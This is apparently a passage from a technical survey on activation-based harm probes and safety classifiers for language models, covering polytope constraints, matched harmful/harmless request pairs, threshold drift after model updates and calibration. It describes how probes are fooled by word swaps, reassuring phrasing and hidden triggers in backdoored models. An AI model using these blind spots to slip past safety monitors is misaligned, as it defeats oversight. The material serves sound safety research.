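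Results on other datasets are more encouraging. On ToxicChat, a set of real user prompts, the polynomial trained on WildGuardMix caught 82.2% of toxic prompts and wrongly flagged 8.0% of harmless ones, while the linear probe caught 78.7% and wrongly flagged 12.5%. Since both error rates fell, a change in threshold alone can't explain the difference. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the share of harmful texts caught rose from 85.4% to 90.0%, but both probes flagged almost a third of the harmless texts. Oldfield and colleagues attribute many of these false flags to stricter labels in the training data.

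### Many linear limits at once

Another way to go beyond a single linear score is to use several. Chen, As and Krause (2025), in *Learning Safety Constraints for Large Language Models*, propose a "safety polytope", a region with flat sides that is meant to contain the safe inputs. If f is a vector of features computed from the activations, the input counts as safe only if

φ_k·f ≤ ξ_k for every k = 1, …, K.

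Each φ_k is a learned direction and each ξ_k a learned limit. The predictor flags any input that violates at least one limit, so the harm score is in effect the largest of the K differences φ_k·f − ξ_k, with a threshold of 0. The two limits A + B ≤ 1.5 and C + D ≤ 1.5 reproduce the four-ingredient rule.

Training needs only safe and unsafe labels. Safe examples must satisfy all the limits, and the training procedure assigns each unsafe example one limit that the example must violate. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) fits a version with 16 limits the same way.

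Chen and colleagues pass the activations through a small nonlinear layer before applying the limits. Without this layer, the safe region would be a convex polytope, so any blend of two safe activation vectors would also count as safe. Such a region cannot exclude a small harmful pocket surrounded by safe inputs, which is a serious restriction near a complicated boundary.

Chen and colleagues used BeaverTails, a large collection of questions and answers labeled for 14 categories of harm, to test how accuracy changes with the number of limits. With the language model Ministral-8B, accuracy rose from 76.8% with one limit to 82.5% with 40. Every test included the nonlinear layer, so the gain of almost six points comes from the additional limits. For the three language models in the study, accuracy improved little beyond about 30 limits, and many limits were rarely active.

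In a separate comparison on three language models, an ordinary neural network with as many parameters was more accurate than the polytope, classifying 97.3%, 92.9% and 87.6% of test examples correctly, against 91.2%, 90.8% and 84.0%. But people can inspect the polytope's limits one by one. One limit came to respond strongly to descriptions of kidnapping and another to bullying, although training used no category labels. Chen and colleagues also used the polytope to push a model's activations back into the safe region during generation, and it did this better than the neural network.

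Uehara, Imai and colleagues (2026) refine the method in *Geometry-Guided Constraint Learning for LLM Safety Classification*. They train a separate polytope for each category of harm and compute the features with a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites activations as a much longer list of mostly zero values from which it can reconstruct the original. On Qwen3.5-9B, two limits were optimal for 12 of the 14 BeaverTails categories, with accuracies of roughly 95% to 99%. On the much smaller Qwen2-1.5B, the simplification sometimes reduced accuracy. For child abuse, two limits reached 83.3%, while five limits without the autoencoder's initialisation reached 93.1%.

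Uehara and colleagues read the convergence on two limits as suggestive evidence that each category has a simple, nearly linear boundary, but their procedure weakens this inference. They group the unsafe examples into clusters and choose the number of clusters with the best silhouette score, which measures how well separated the clusters are. The score is undefined for a single cluster, so two was effectively the smallest possible answer. The result suggests that many limits are unnecessary, but it doesn't show whether a second limit adds anything to the first.

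Uehara and colleagues also replaced the flat limits with cones of adjustable width. In a single model for all categories, cones reached 95.6% accuracy and flat limits 94.0%, though they attributed the difference to uneven scaling of the flat limits. All of these tests used examples from the same collection as the training data, and none involved attacks.

### How kinds of harm are arranged in activations

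A single linear probe should struggle to cover different kinds of harm if they shift activations in very different directions. In *Death by a Thousand Directions*, Shah, Angeline and colleagues (2025) trained a separate linear probe on Llama 3.1 8B for each of 55 kinds of harm, such as racial hate and employment scams. In every layer but one, a single direction accounted for at least 95% of the total squared length of the 55 weight vectors, which means the probes pointed almost the same way.

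That direction holds only part of the information. When Shah and colleagues removed each probe's direction from the activations and trained new probes on what remained, the new probes also reached high accuracy. Each original probe learned from only ten harmful prompts and ten safe ones, and the safe ones were ordinary instructions from another collection. The common direction may therefore partly reflect a difference in style between the two collections.

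Performance on new data somewhat supports this worry. Shah and colleagues combined the probes by flagging an input if any of the 55 did, which amounts to a polytope with 55 limits. The individual probes averaged 90% accuracy on their own test data, but the combination reached only 65% on an outside set of harmful requests and harmless mathematics problems.

Other studies disagree about how concentrated the signal is. *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (2026) also projects out the harm direction and refits, and concludes that little of the signal lies in other directions. *Analysing Self-Harm Representations in Language Models* (2026) finds that the signal for self-harm is spread widely across the activations of a Gemma model, although a linear probe can still read it. *HarmThoughts* (2026) finds that different types of harmful behaviour in models'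 written reasoning occupy distinct directions in all four models it examines.

Whether a linear probe can handle combined harm depends on whether a flat surface separates the activations for AB and CD from those for AC and BD. The results above don't establish this either way. A linear probe can add up a signal spread over a thousand coordinates, so a diffuse signal doesn't by itself rule out a linear probe. And all 55 kinds of harm could share one direction simply because most of the example prompts contain an obviously alarming word.

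### Why the average gains are small

Two things could explain why the gain on WildGuardMix is only 0.9 points. Language models may already combine the relevant information, so that harm is nearly linear in their activations and a richer probe has little to add. Or the benchmark may contain so few combined harms that classifying all of them correctly would barely improve a probe's score.

The geometry of the harm subcategories suggests that harm is nearly linear in the model's representations, and a result from a different task supports this by analogy. *Hallucination Is Linearly Decodable from Mid-Layer Hidden States in Quantized LLMs* (2026) compares linear probes with small neural networks at detecting false answers. Their AUROCs never differ by more than 0.01 across 12 combinations of model and dataset. We would expect this if good representations generally make such properties linear.

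But a small average gain is weak evidence. Suppose a linear probe has precision and recall of 88%, and a richer probe catches an additional 1.5% of the harmful prompts with no new false flags. F1 rises from 88.0 to 88.8, which is about the gain on Gemma 3. If combined harms made up 1.5% of the harmful prompts and the linear probe missed them all, a richer probe that caught every one would produce the same small gain.

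Scores on these benchmarks also seem to depend mostly on things other than understanding combinations. Tsatsos found that linear probes clearly beat methods based on words alone on prompts designed to defeat keyword matching, but much of the advantage disappeared on an independent set of prompts. Oldfield and colleagues trained a linear probe with 5,377 parameters on WildGuardMix. It reached an F1 of 86.9 on that benchmark, compared with 76.9 for Llama Guard 3, a safety classifier with 8 billion parameters and its own harm policy. The probe probably benefited from learning the benchmark's labelling standard, since it can hardly be better than the larger model at understanding combinations.

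Both explanations are probably partly true. For combined harm, the scarcity of test cases seems the safer explanation, because the probe experiments above did not systematically recombine harmful and harmless parts. The vision-language models tested on such combinations often failed, and the largest category gains for polynomial probes are hard to reconcile with harm being linear throughout. Matched pairs, the subject of the next section, are a more precise test than a general benchmark.

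### Rules that a predictor can represent but not learn

Even a predictor flexible enough to represent the true rule may fail to learn it from examples. In *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics*, Haralambiev (2026) argues this for language models that behave harmfully on certain trigger inputs. The argument relies on pseudorandom functions, whose outputs no feasible computation can tell from coin flips without a secret key.

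Suppose an input is harmful exactly when a pseudorandom function returns 1. A neural network can represent this rule, since anyone with the key can compute it quickly. But no feasible training method can produce a predictor that is right on new inputs noticeably more than half the time. Such a predictor would beat chance on the function but not on real coin flips, so it could tell the two apart, which the definition of a pseudorandom function rules out. A more flexible probe would only memorise its training examples better.

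The proof assumes that pseudorandom functions exist, which follows if some functions are easy to compute but hard to invert. The existence of such functions is an unproven but standard assumption in cryptography. The proof also assumes that the harmful inputs follow a pseudorandom rule, and Haralambiev acknowledges that this is an open question for real models. In the accompanying experiments, probes largely missed one model trained to be hostile towards people who ask about weight loss. Such questions are easy to recognise from their wording, so cryptographic hardness cannot explain why the probes failed.

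Haralambiev applies the theorem to probes by reasoning that activations are easy to compute from the input, so a probe on them is another feasible algorithm. This argument holds only if the activations do not depend on the key. A network that acts on a secret trigger has to compute whether the trigger is present, and a probe may be able to read the answer from the activations without learning the rule.

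Polytopes can also be hard to learn. Tiegel (2024), in *Improved Hardness Results for Learning Intersections of Halfspaces*, notes that nobody knows an efficient general method for learning a region bounded by just two linear limits. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) states a stronger result for regions with more limits. With n input features, learning a region bounded by n^ε limits is infeasible for any fixed ε > 0, even if the learner may return a predictor of any form. That theorem depends on a cryptographic assumption about lattices and on specially constructed input distributions. Ordinary gradient descent did find useful polytopes on BeaverTails, so real data are evidently easier than the worst case.

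Ordinary harms also differ from pseudorandom functions, which are unlearnable because their keys are secret. Developers write down their harm policies, and annotators apply them. Similar requests usually have similar consequences, so a predictor can generalize from examples to new cases.

A milder version of the problem arises without cryptography. Among 1,000 ingredients there are 499,500 possible pairs. If 500 of these were dangerous and followed no pattern, a predictor trained on labels for a random tenth of all pairs would see about 50 dangerous ones and have no way to identify the other 450, however flexible it was. Real hazards have patterns, and a language model may have learned many of them from its general training. If so, a probe only has to find where the model represents the danger, which takes far fewer examples than learning every pair. A developer can test this by keeping some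 dangerous combinations out of the probe's training data and checking whether the probe ranks them above harmless combinations that include the same ingredients.

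## Harm probes tested on look-alike requests

A probe can score almost perfectly on a benchmark without detecting harm. The harmful prompts often come from one collection and the harmless prompts from another, so the two groups differ in topic, vocabulary and phrasing, and a linear probe can use any of these differences to separate them. Tests on look-alike requests remove some of these differences by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones that share their words, phrasing or topic.

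Three studies that tested probes on look-alike requests found many more errors than on ordinary benchmarks. The activations may lack the information that separates harmful requests from harmless ones, or they may contain it but the probe did not learn to use it from its training data. The right answer may also depend on facts outside the text, such as whether the sender has permission to test a computer system.

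### Harmless requests phrased like harmful ones

Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, trained probes on seven language models with 4 to 72 billion parameters. Each probe read the final layer's activations at the last token of the prompt. They trained each one on one collection of harmful prompts and one of harmless prompts. On held-out prompts from the same two collections, accuracy was consistently above 98%.

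A classifier that only counted words and short word sequences did nearly as well, with accuracies from 84% to 100%, mostly above 95%. This shows that the task is easy, but not that the probes rely on words, since two methods can reach the same accuracy in different ways. Probes on three models also classified 94% to 98% of familiar prompts correctly from the first layer, where a model has barely begun to combine the words of the prompt. This suggests more strongly that the probes rely on words.

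Wang and colleagues then tested directly whether the probes relied on phrasing. They had the language model GPT-4o replace the harmful words in each prompt with harmless ones and keep the grammar, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". Probes on three models still flagged between 63% and 92% of these harmless prompts, depending on the model and the data. When GPT-4o rephrased the harmless prompts without changing their meaning, the probes flagged at most 17% of them in the cases tested, so phrasing caused most of these false flags.

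Single words also cause the probes to make errors. The probes flagged 40% to 80% of the harmless prompts in XSTest, which deliberately contain alarming words. Replacing the linear classifier with a small neural network made little difference on the word-swapped prompts, where every type of classifier tested had an accuracy between about 23% and 30%.

### Lost ranking or a misplaced threshold

The study's lowest accuracies come from harmful collections that were not used in training. Wang and colleagues trained probes on ordinary instructions from Alpaca and harmful prompts from either BeaverTails or ForbiddenQuestions. They tested them on Dolly, another collection of ordinary instructions, and on two harmful collections, HarmBench and AdvBench. Each test collection contains only one class, so accuracy on a harmful collection is the share of its prompts that the probe flags. The table gives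 results for three of the seven models.

| Language model | Harmful training data | Harmless Dolly prompts flagged | HarmBench prompts flagged | AdvBench prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTails | 14.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8% | 7.5% | 15.2% |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTails | 20.8% | 16.5% | 21.7% |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2% | 0.0% | 1.2% |
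| Qwen2.5 7B | BeaverTails | 18.6% | 10.5% | 12.1% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | ForbiddenQuestions | 4.8% | 0.5% | 1.5% |

A probe with a catch rate near zero can still rank harmful prompts above harmless ones. If every HarmBench prompt scored just below the threshold and every Dolly prompt far below it, the catch rate would be 0% and the AUROC would be 1. *Measuring the Wrong Thing* (2026) points out that a change in the data can break the ranking, the numerical meaning of the scores, or only the threshold, and that a single result at a fixed threshold cannot show which.

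The flagged Dolly prompts rule out this benign explanation in some cases. With Gemma 3 27B and ForbiddenQuestions, 10.2% of Dolly prompts scored above the threshold and no HarmBench prompt did. The harmless prompt therefore scores higher in at least 10.2% of harmful-harmless pairs, so the AUROC is at most 0.898. It could be far lower, because the order of the remaining prompts can't be inferred from the flagged shares.

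The seven models give 28 comparisons between Dolly and a harmful collection. In 14, the probe flagged a larger share of the harmless prompts than of the harmful ones, which is worse than flagging at random. A misplaced threshold alone cannot produce this result, because if the probe still ranked harmful prompts above harmless ones, any threshold would flag at least as large a share of the harmful prompts. In the other 14, the threshold may account for much of the failure. Wang and colleagues report accuracies but not AUROCs for these tests, so the effects of poor ranking and a misplaced threshold cannot be fully separated.

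The training data may explain the worst results. ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while Alpaca consists mostly of instructions. A probe could separate the two by learning to tell questions from instructions, and would then classify the harmful instructions in AdvBench and HarmBench as harmless.

### Reusing a probe on a new model

Tsatsos reported AUROCs as well as catch rates, and found a clearer case of a misplaced threshold. The study trained probes on XSTest, each time holding out one type of harmless prompt and its harmful counterparts for testing, so a probe tested on "kill a Python process" had seen no prompts of that type. The probes' AUROC ranged from 0.878 to 0.931 across four language models, compared with 0.728 for the best classifier that saw only the text.

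The advantage was smaller on a separate set of prompts from OR-Bench, which had 655 toxic prompts and 1,319 harmless ones that sound harmful. The probes reached AUROCs of 0.669 to 0.840, which is 0.03 to 0.20 higher than the text classifier's 0.640. At their default threshold, the probes flagged 59% to 81% of the toxic prompts and 29% to 42% of the harmless ones, compared with at most 3% of ordinary Alpaca instructions.

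Tsatsos then chose a threshold that caught 90% of the harmful XSTest prompts and applied it to OR-Bench, where it caught only 19% to 34% of the toxic prompts. The threshold failed even though the same probes ranked toxic prompts above ordinary instructions very well, with AUROCs from 0.944 to 0.998. The probes were much worse at ranking toxic prompts above harmless prompts that sound harmful. Overfitting may explain part of the gap between the two collections, because an overfitted probe gives its own training prompts extreme scores.

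The study mainly aimed to test whether a probe still works when a developer replaces the model underneath it. Tsatsos trained each probe on a base model, which has learned only to predict text, and applied it unchanged to two successors: the developer's chat model and a reasoning model trained on text written by DeepSeek-R1. The AUROC changed by −0.011 to +0.027 on XSTest and by −0.015 to +0.053 on OR-Bench.

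The probes kept their accuracy although the successors represented harm somewhat differently. The direction from the average harmless prompt to the average harmful prompt rotated by 17° to 35°. If each class formed a round, bell-shaped cloud of activations and the rotation were the only source of loss, a probe would keep a share cos θ of the separation between the classes, where θ is the angle. At 30° the share is 0.87. An AUROC of 0.93 would then fall only to

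Φ(0.87 × Φ⁻¹(0.93)) = 0.90,

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. In practice the probes kept even more on the reasoning models, between 88% and 98% of the separation. Part of the rotation probably lay at right angles to the probe's weights, where it cannot affect the score.

A probe's old threshold can fail even when its AUROC is stable. On the reasoning models, the transferred probes flagged 38% to 68% of the harmless OR-Bench prompts, up from 29% to 42% on the base models, although the AUROC had hardly changed. *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates* (2026) describes the same pattern after routine model updates, where the false-flag rate at the old threshold moves while AUROC changes little.

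These results cover two base-model families, Qwen2.5 and Llama 3.1, and one method for making reasoning models. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some apparent false flags may reflect disagreement about what counts as harmful.

### Matched pairs on the same topic

OR-Bench compares harmful prompts with harmless ones but does not pair them by topic. For *The Entanglement Wall*, Schwarz (2026) built 450 matched pairs to test whether a probe can tell harmful requests from legitimate work on the same subject. One request might ask for help adapting a malicious program for unauthorised use, while its partner asks for help analysing the program during an authorised investigation.

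Language models drafted the requests, and Schwarz reviewed and labelled every pair. The two requests in each pair had to share a concrete topic and a similar form. The harmful one had to ask for an action that would materially enable or carry out harm, so dangerous vocabulary alone was not enough. There are four separate sets, of 70, 120, 217 and 43 pairs. The set of 70 is the main test, partly because its initial review was blind to which request was meant to be harmful.

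The probes came from an ordinary benchmark task. For each of five language models, Schwarz took 100 harmful AdvBench requests and 100 harmless Alpaca requests, and computed the mean activation vectors μ_harm and μ_safe. The score of a new request with activation vector z is

s = v·z, where v = (μ_harm − μ_safe) / ‖μ_harm − μ_safe‖.

Each coordinate of z is its largest value across the request's tokens. Schwarz used a second set of 200 requests to choose the layer and the threshold. The threshold was the fifth percentile of the harmful requests' scores, so about 95% of similar harmful requests would score above it. Schwarz then applied the probe and threshold unchanged to the matched pairs.

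In the table, "ordinary AUROC" compares 320 new AdvBench requests with the 250 harmless XSTest prompts. The next five columns cover the main 70 pairs. "Pairs in order" is the share of pairs in which the harmful request scores higher than its partner. "Error after refitting" is the average of the miss rate and false-flag rate when the threshold is set on other matched pairs.

| Language model | Ordinary AUROC | AUROC on pairs | Pairs in order | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Error after refitting |
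|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.998 | 0.701 | 83% | 100% | 99% | 33% |
| Mistral 7B | 0.996 | 0.751 | 89% | 99% | 99% | 33% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.999 | 0.812 | 93% | 94% | 81% | 23% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 0.997 | 0.818 | 93% | 100% | 97% | 29% |
| Qwen 2.5 32B | 0.999 | 0.860 | 93% | 94% | 69% | 23% |

At the original threshold, the Llama probe caught every harmful request but also blocked 69 of the 70 harmless ones, so it did little better than a rule that blocks everything. The results on the other three sets were similar. The thresholds caught 84% to 100% of harmful requests and blocked 47% to 100% of their harmless partners.

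This problem did not show up on XSTest, where the same thresholds blocked at most three of the 250 harmless prompts. Wang and colleagues' probes had flagged 40% to 80% of those prompts. The difference may come from where the thresholds lie. Wang and colleagues used the classifier's default boundary between its two training sets, whereas Schwarz's threshold is at the lower end of the harmful scores, which can be much further from the harmless ones.

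Length may also contribute to the high scores on the pairs. Each request in the main set has 20 to 38 words, many more than an XSTest prompt such as "How can I kill a Python process?". Taking the maximum over more tokens can raise a coordinate but never lower it, which could push the whole set above the threshold. Length would not explain the error that remains after refitting, because the refitted threshold comes from requests of similar length.

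Schwarz set criteria in advance for an "entanglement wall". The probe had to have an ordinary AUROC of at least 0.95, and its AUROC had to fall by more than 0.10 on the pairs. It also had to order more than half of the pairs correctly, still have an error above 20% after refitting, and show a clear problem at the original threshold. Each condition had to hold at the cautious end of a 95% confidence interval. The Llama probe and both Mistral probes met all of them. The two Qwen probes gave mixed results because their error after refitting could plausibly be as low as 17%. For Qwen 2.5 32B, the fall in AUROC could also be as small as 0.09.

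### Why correctly ordered pairs can still defeat a threshold

A probe can put 93% of pairs in the right order and still have an error of 23% to 29%, because the order within a pair depends only on the difference between its two scores, while a single threshold has to work for every pair.

Suppose three pairs have these scores:

| Topic | Harmful request | Harmless partner |
|---|---|---|
| Malware | 9 | 8 |
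| Fraud | 6 | 5 |
| Harassment | 3 | 2 |

In every pair, the harmful request scores higher than the harmless one. But the harmless malware request scores above the harmful fraud and harassment requests, and the AUROC over all nine combinations of a harmful and a harmless request is only 6/9, or 0.67. No threshold brings the average of the miss rate and false-flag rate below one third. For example, a threshold of 5.5 misses the harmful harassment request and blocks the harmless malware request.

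Schwarz's figures allow a rough estimate of how much the two members of a pair share. Suppose that a score is the sum of a part common to the pair, a fixed increase for harmful requests, and noise specific to each request, and that the common part and the noise follow bell curves. Let ρ be the common part's share of the variance among requests with the same label. Then

Φ⁻¹(AUROC) = √(1 − ρ) · Φ⁻¹(share of pairs in order).

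This gives ρ ≈ 0.69 for Llama and 0.46 for Qwen 2.5 32B. On these assumptions, roughly half to two thirds of the variation comes from what the two requests share, such as topic and wording, which doesn't help tell them apart. Schwarz's own check is consistent with this. Exchanging harmless partners within the same broad category reduced the share of correctly ordered pairs for all five models, though the drop for Qwen 2.5 32B was of borderline statistical significance.

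Refitting the threshold helps only to a point. Under the same assumptions, with two bell curves of equal width, an AUROC of 0.701 implies an error of at least 35%, and an AUROC of 0.860 implies at least 22%. Schwarz observed errors of 33% and 23%, respectively. Refitting corrected the misplaced threshold, and the remaining error is about what we would expect from the weaker ranking.

### Changing the classifier and the training data

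The probe's simple construction could be at fault, so Schwarz trained three other classifiers on the same activations and 200 requests: logistic regression, which is also linear, a small neural network, and a support vector machine with a curved boundary. Each classifier's threshold was again the fifth percentile of its scores on harmful requests.

Schwarz also varied the training data, using three of the five language models. One probe learned from about 3,000 requests in 43 categories, 24 harmful and 19 harmless, none of which came from the matched pairs. It used "whitened" mean differences, which give less weight to directions in which activations vary a lot among requests with the same label. In the standard form, the weights are

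w = Σ⁻¹(μ_harm − μ_safe),

where Σ is the covariance matrix within the classes. Suppose the two means differ by 1 along a "topic" direction and by 1 along an "action" direction, with standard deviations of 3 and 0.5. The plain difference weights both directions equally. Whitening divides by the variances, 9 and 0.25, so the action direction gets 36 times the weight of the topic direction.

The last group of classifiers learned from the labels of the matched pairs, with both members of each pair always kept together in either the training data or the test data.

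| Classifier and training data | AUROC on the main pairs | Harmful caught | Harmless blocked | Error after refitting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean difference, 200 ordinary requests | 0.701–0.860 | 94–100% | 69–99% | 23–33% |
| Logistic regression, same 200 | 0.799–0.893 | 43–67% | 1–7% | 16–30% |
| Curved support vector machine, same 200 | 0.726–0.803 | 20–57% | 1–21% | 23–38% |
| Small neural network, same 200 | 0.778–0.876 | 29–53% | 0–6% | 18–36% |
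| Whitened difference, 3,000 varied requests | 0.945–0.974 | 94–97% | 16–26% | 7–9% |
| Classifiers trained on matched pairs | 0.980–0.995 | not tested | not tested | 4–11% |

With the same 200 requests, the other classifiers blocked far fewer harmless partners but missed between a third and four fifths of the harmful requests. Nonlinearity did not help, as logistic regression had a higher AUROC on the pairs than either nonlinear classifier for every language model. A richer predictor is of little use for repairing a linear score when the training data contain no examples of where the boundary should curve.

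The improvement was much larger with different training data. The whitened probe was trained without any labels from the pairs, yet it ranked all 70 correctly. At a threshold chosen without the pairs, it caught nearly all the harmful requests and blocked about a fifth of their harmless partners. On the other three sets, it caught 81% to 91% of harmful requests and blocked 5% to 14% of harmless ones. The prompt format and the way of combining tokens also changed, so the improvement can't be attributed to the data alone. Schwarz also chose this method for the threshold test after seeing how well it ranked the pairs, so it might do less well on new pairs.

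Training on the pairs almost removed the problem, even for logistic regression. For these three models, a flat surface therefore nearly separates the harmful requests from their partners. Classifiers trained on the main set also reached AUROCs from 0.930 to 0.982 on the sets of 120 and 217.

### Surface cues inside the pairs

The success of matched training is weaker evidence than it looks, because a classifier that counted words, with no access to activations, reached an AUROC of 0.955 on the main set after training on its labels. Harmful and harmless partners must therefore differ systematically in wording. For instance, legitimate requests may often contain words such as "review" or "audit". When trained on ordinary data, the word counter did not learn to use these cues, and its AUROC on the pairs was only 0.535.

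Probes trained on matched labels still made fewer errors than word counts, at 4% to 11% compared with 12%. Some of this advantage could come from better information about what the user is requesting, but the activations also contain the wording, so how much is unclear from this comparison. A harder test would reverse the cues by including harmful requests that use the language of auditing and harmless ones that do not.

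The labels seem fairly reliable. Schwarz had another language model, GPT-5.6 Sol, label all 900 requests separately, and it agreed with 94% of the original labels. Removing the pairs with contradictory labels changed no AUROC by more than 0.024. However, no second person labelled the pairs. The model also judged the two requests in a pair to have the same form in only 72% of its assessments, so many pairs are less closely matched than intended.

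The sample also limits how far the percentages generalize. All requests were single messages in English, and the main set has only seven pairs in each of ten categories. The pairs are deliberately difficult, so the false-flag rate of 69% to 99% is not an estimate for ordinary traffic. It is more relevant to people who work legitimately with dangerous material, such as security researchers and content moderators, because most of their requests may resemble the harmless requests in the pairs.

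### Probes for high-stakes conversations

Some probes transfer well to new data. McKenzie and colleagues trained probes to recognise high-stakes conversations, in which a language model's answers or actions could have serious consequences. On six datasets that differed considerably from the training data, probes on Llama 3.3 70B had a mean AUROC of 0.916, and probes on two smaller models averaged 0.887 and 0.913. A classifier based on word statistics did much worse there, so the probes were detecting more than alarming words.

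The training data suited the task unusually well because they left a probe fewer shortcuts than AdvBench and Alpaca do. GPT-4o generated pairs of high-stakes and low-stakes situations, then wrote a message for each situation, with instructions to make the two messages as similar as possible. The messages varied in language, length, tone and style. McKenzie and colleagues also removed examples in which words such as "minor" or "trivial" revealed the label.

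Adding just 32 examples from the setting where the probe will be used improved the mean AUROC further. With enough such examples, the probes outperformed Llama 3.3 70B judging the conversations directly.

The test collections contained few cases near the boundary because McKenzie and colleagues had GPT-4o rate the stakes of each conversation from 1 to 10, then discarded those rated 4 to 7 and those with low-confidence ratings. High stakes also differ from harmful intent. A question about a medical emergency is high-stakes but legitimate, so a probe can correctly identify serious subjects without distinguishing requests a model should help with from those it should refuse.

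The probe showed familiar weaknesses on handwritten look-alikes. It classified a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the word "emergency" was removed. It also made mistakes on prompts that used ethical language for unethical purposes, such as a plea for "responsible money laundering".

The probe's design explains how reassuring words can hide a dangerous one. It gives each token i, with activation vector x_i, a value θ_v·x_i, and averages the values with weights that depend on a second learned direction θ_q:

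s = Σ_i a_i (θ_v·x_i), where a_i = e^(θ_q·x_i) / Σ_j e^(θ_q·x_j).

In one example, the word "jammer" had a high value, but most of the weight went to "research" and "purposes", so the probe classified the message as low-stakes. If "jammer" has a value of 6 and a weight of 0.1, and the other words have an average value of −1 and a total weight of 0.9, the score is 0.6 − 0.9 = −0.3, because "jammer" has too little weight to offset the other words.

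These results are compatible with Schwarz's. A mean AUROC of 0.916 on varied conversations shows that a probe can transfer well when its training data vary in wording and topic, but not that it can separate requests that differ only in what the sender wants done.

### Information, training data and authorisation

Poor training data seem to be the main reason Wang and colleagues' probes failed. When the researchers asked three of the language models directly whether prompts were harmful, the models classified 96.5% to 100% correctly on four collections, including AdvBench and HarmBench. The models could evidently recognise these harmful requests, although a probe on the activations at one token missed most of them. The researchers did not ask the models about the word-swapped prompts, so this test does not show how well the models handle close look-alikes.

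Schwarz tested that on 151 of the matched pairs by showing Qwen 2.5 32B both requests and asking which was more harmful. It chose correctly 97.7% of the time, while the probe on the same model ranked 87.4% of the pairs correctly. Part of this gap arises because comparing two visible requests is easier than scoring each alone. But the model could correctly order most of the pairs that its probe got wrong.

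This, together with the success of matched training on three smaller models, makes it unlikely that missing information caused most of the errors on Schwarz's pairs. Dangerous topics and dangerous actions nearly always occurred together in the ordinary training data, so training did little to make the probes distinguish them. It is less certain whether a linear probe can use the information in the two larger models, since Schwarz did not train classifiers on matched labels there.

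The errors of Tsatsos's probes on OR-Bench are harder to explain. Probes for the successor models did somewhat better in most cases, with AUROCs from 0.713 to 0.871, but they were also trained only on XSTest. Training a probe on part of OR-Bench and testing it on the rest would show how much of the remaining error comes from the training data.

Better data cannot supply facts missing from the request. Schwarz writes the correct label as H = h(T, I, C), where T is the text, I the sender's intent and C the context, including authorisation. A probe receives only T. If nine defenders and one attacker send the same request to scan a network for weaknesses, the probe gives all ten the same score. Blocking them all wrongly flags the nine defenders, and allowing them all misses the attacker. The most accurate probability of harm a probe could give each request is 0.1.

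Schwarz labelled each request by what it asked for and counted authorisation only if the text mentioned it, so this limit did not cause the errors measured on the matched pairs. It could cause more errors in real use, where anyone can type that they have permission. Separating the attacker from the nine defenders would take evidence from outside the message, such as a verified role or proof that the sender owns the network.

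## Calibration and the choice of threshold

The ideal score for the ten identical scan requests is 0.1, because one of them comes from an attacker. Whether a system should flag them also depends on the relative harm of missing an attack and flagging a legitimate request, and on whether the score is calibrated, meaning that about 10% of the inputs with that score are harmful.

### From costs to a threshold

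Let c_m be the cost of a miss, c_f the cost of a false flag, and p the probability that an input is harmful. Flagging the input has an expected cost of (1 − p)c_f, because the flag is wrong only if the input is harmless. Letting it through has an expected cost of p·c_m. Flagging is therefore cheaper when p·c_m > (1 − p)c_f, which rearranges to

p > c_f / (c_f + c_m).

A threshold of 0.5 is right only if the two errors are equally harmful. If a miss is 99 times as harmful as a false flag, the threshold should be 0.01. The system should then flag all ten scan requests, since nine false flags do far less harm than one miss.

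With a threshold as low as 1%, small errors in the predicted probability can lead to much worse decisions. Suppose a predictor gives 1,000 requests a harm probability of 0.5%, but 3% of them are harmful. The rule lets them all through, and the 30 misses are as bad as 2,970 false flags. Flagging all 1,000 would have produced only 970 false flags and no misses. If the two kinds of error were equally bad, the threshold would be 50%, and the same mistake in the probability would not change any decisions.

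### Expected calibration error

The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). For a classifier with two possible verdicts, it normally uses confidence, the probability that the classifier gives to its own verdict. An input with a 3% probability of harm gets the verdict "safe" with 97% confidence. To compute ECE, one sorts N inputs into M bins by confidence and takes

ECE = Σ_{m=1…M} (|B_m| / N) · |acc(B_m) − conf(B_m)|,

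where B_m is the set of inputs in bin m, acc is the share of their verdicts that are right, and conf is their average confidence. Here is an invented example with 1,000 inputs:

| Confidence | Inputs | Average confidence | Correct verdicts | Gap (points) | Contribution to ECE (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 50% | 5 | 0.5 |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 65% | 10 | 2.0 |
| 90–100% | 700 | 97% | 87% | 10 | 7.0 |

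The ECE is 9.5%, and the classifier is overconfident in every bin.

Expected calibration error (ECE) may reveal little about calibration near a threshold of 1%. A classifier that gives an input a 1% probability of harm is 99% confident that the input is safe. The input therefore falls in the top confidence bin (90–100%), along with every other input whose harm probability is below 10% or above 90%. Errors within the bin can cancel. Suppose a classifier calls half of the bin's inputs safe with 99% confidence and is correct on 95% of them, and calls the other half unsafe with 93% confidence and is correct on 97%. Average confidence and accuracy are both 96%, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, even though 5% of the inputs given a 1% harm probability are harmful.

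Directly checking calibration at 1% takes many labels. Among 1,000 inputs with a stated probability of 1%, we would expect about ten harmful ones, and a count of ten is compatible with a true rate from about 0.5% to 1.8%.

### How well calibrated safety classifiers are

In an early study from 2024, Liu and colleagues measured the calibration of nine safety classifiers on twelve benchmarks. WildGuard had the lowest average ECE on requests, at 14.4%, and MD-Judge had the lowest on answers, at 11.4%. Results for a single classifier varied widely between benchmarks. Llama Guard's ECE was 9.0% on OpenAI's moderation dataset and 68.1% on requests from HarmBench. On the WildGuardMix requests, Llama Guard, Llama Guard 3 and WildGuard made most of their predictions with more than 90% confidence.

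Classifiers make some errors because their scores for an answer depend partly on the request before it. When Liu and colleagues replaced each answer with a single space, which cannot be harmful, Llama Guard 3 gave "safe" an average probability of 62.9% after harmless requests but only 16.4% after harmful ones.

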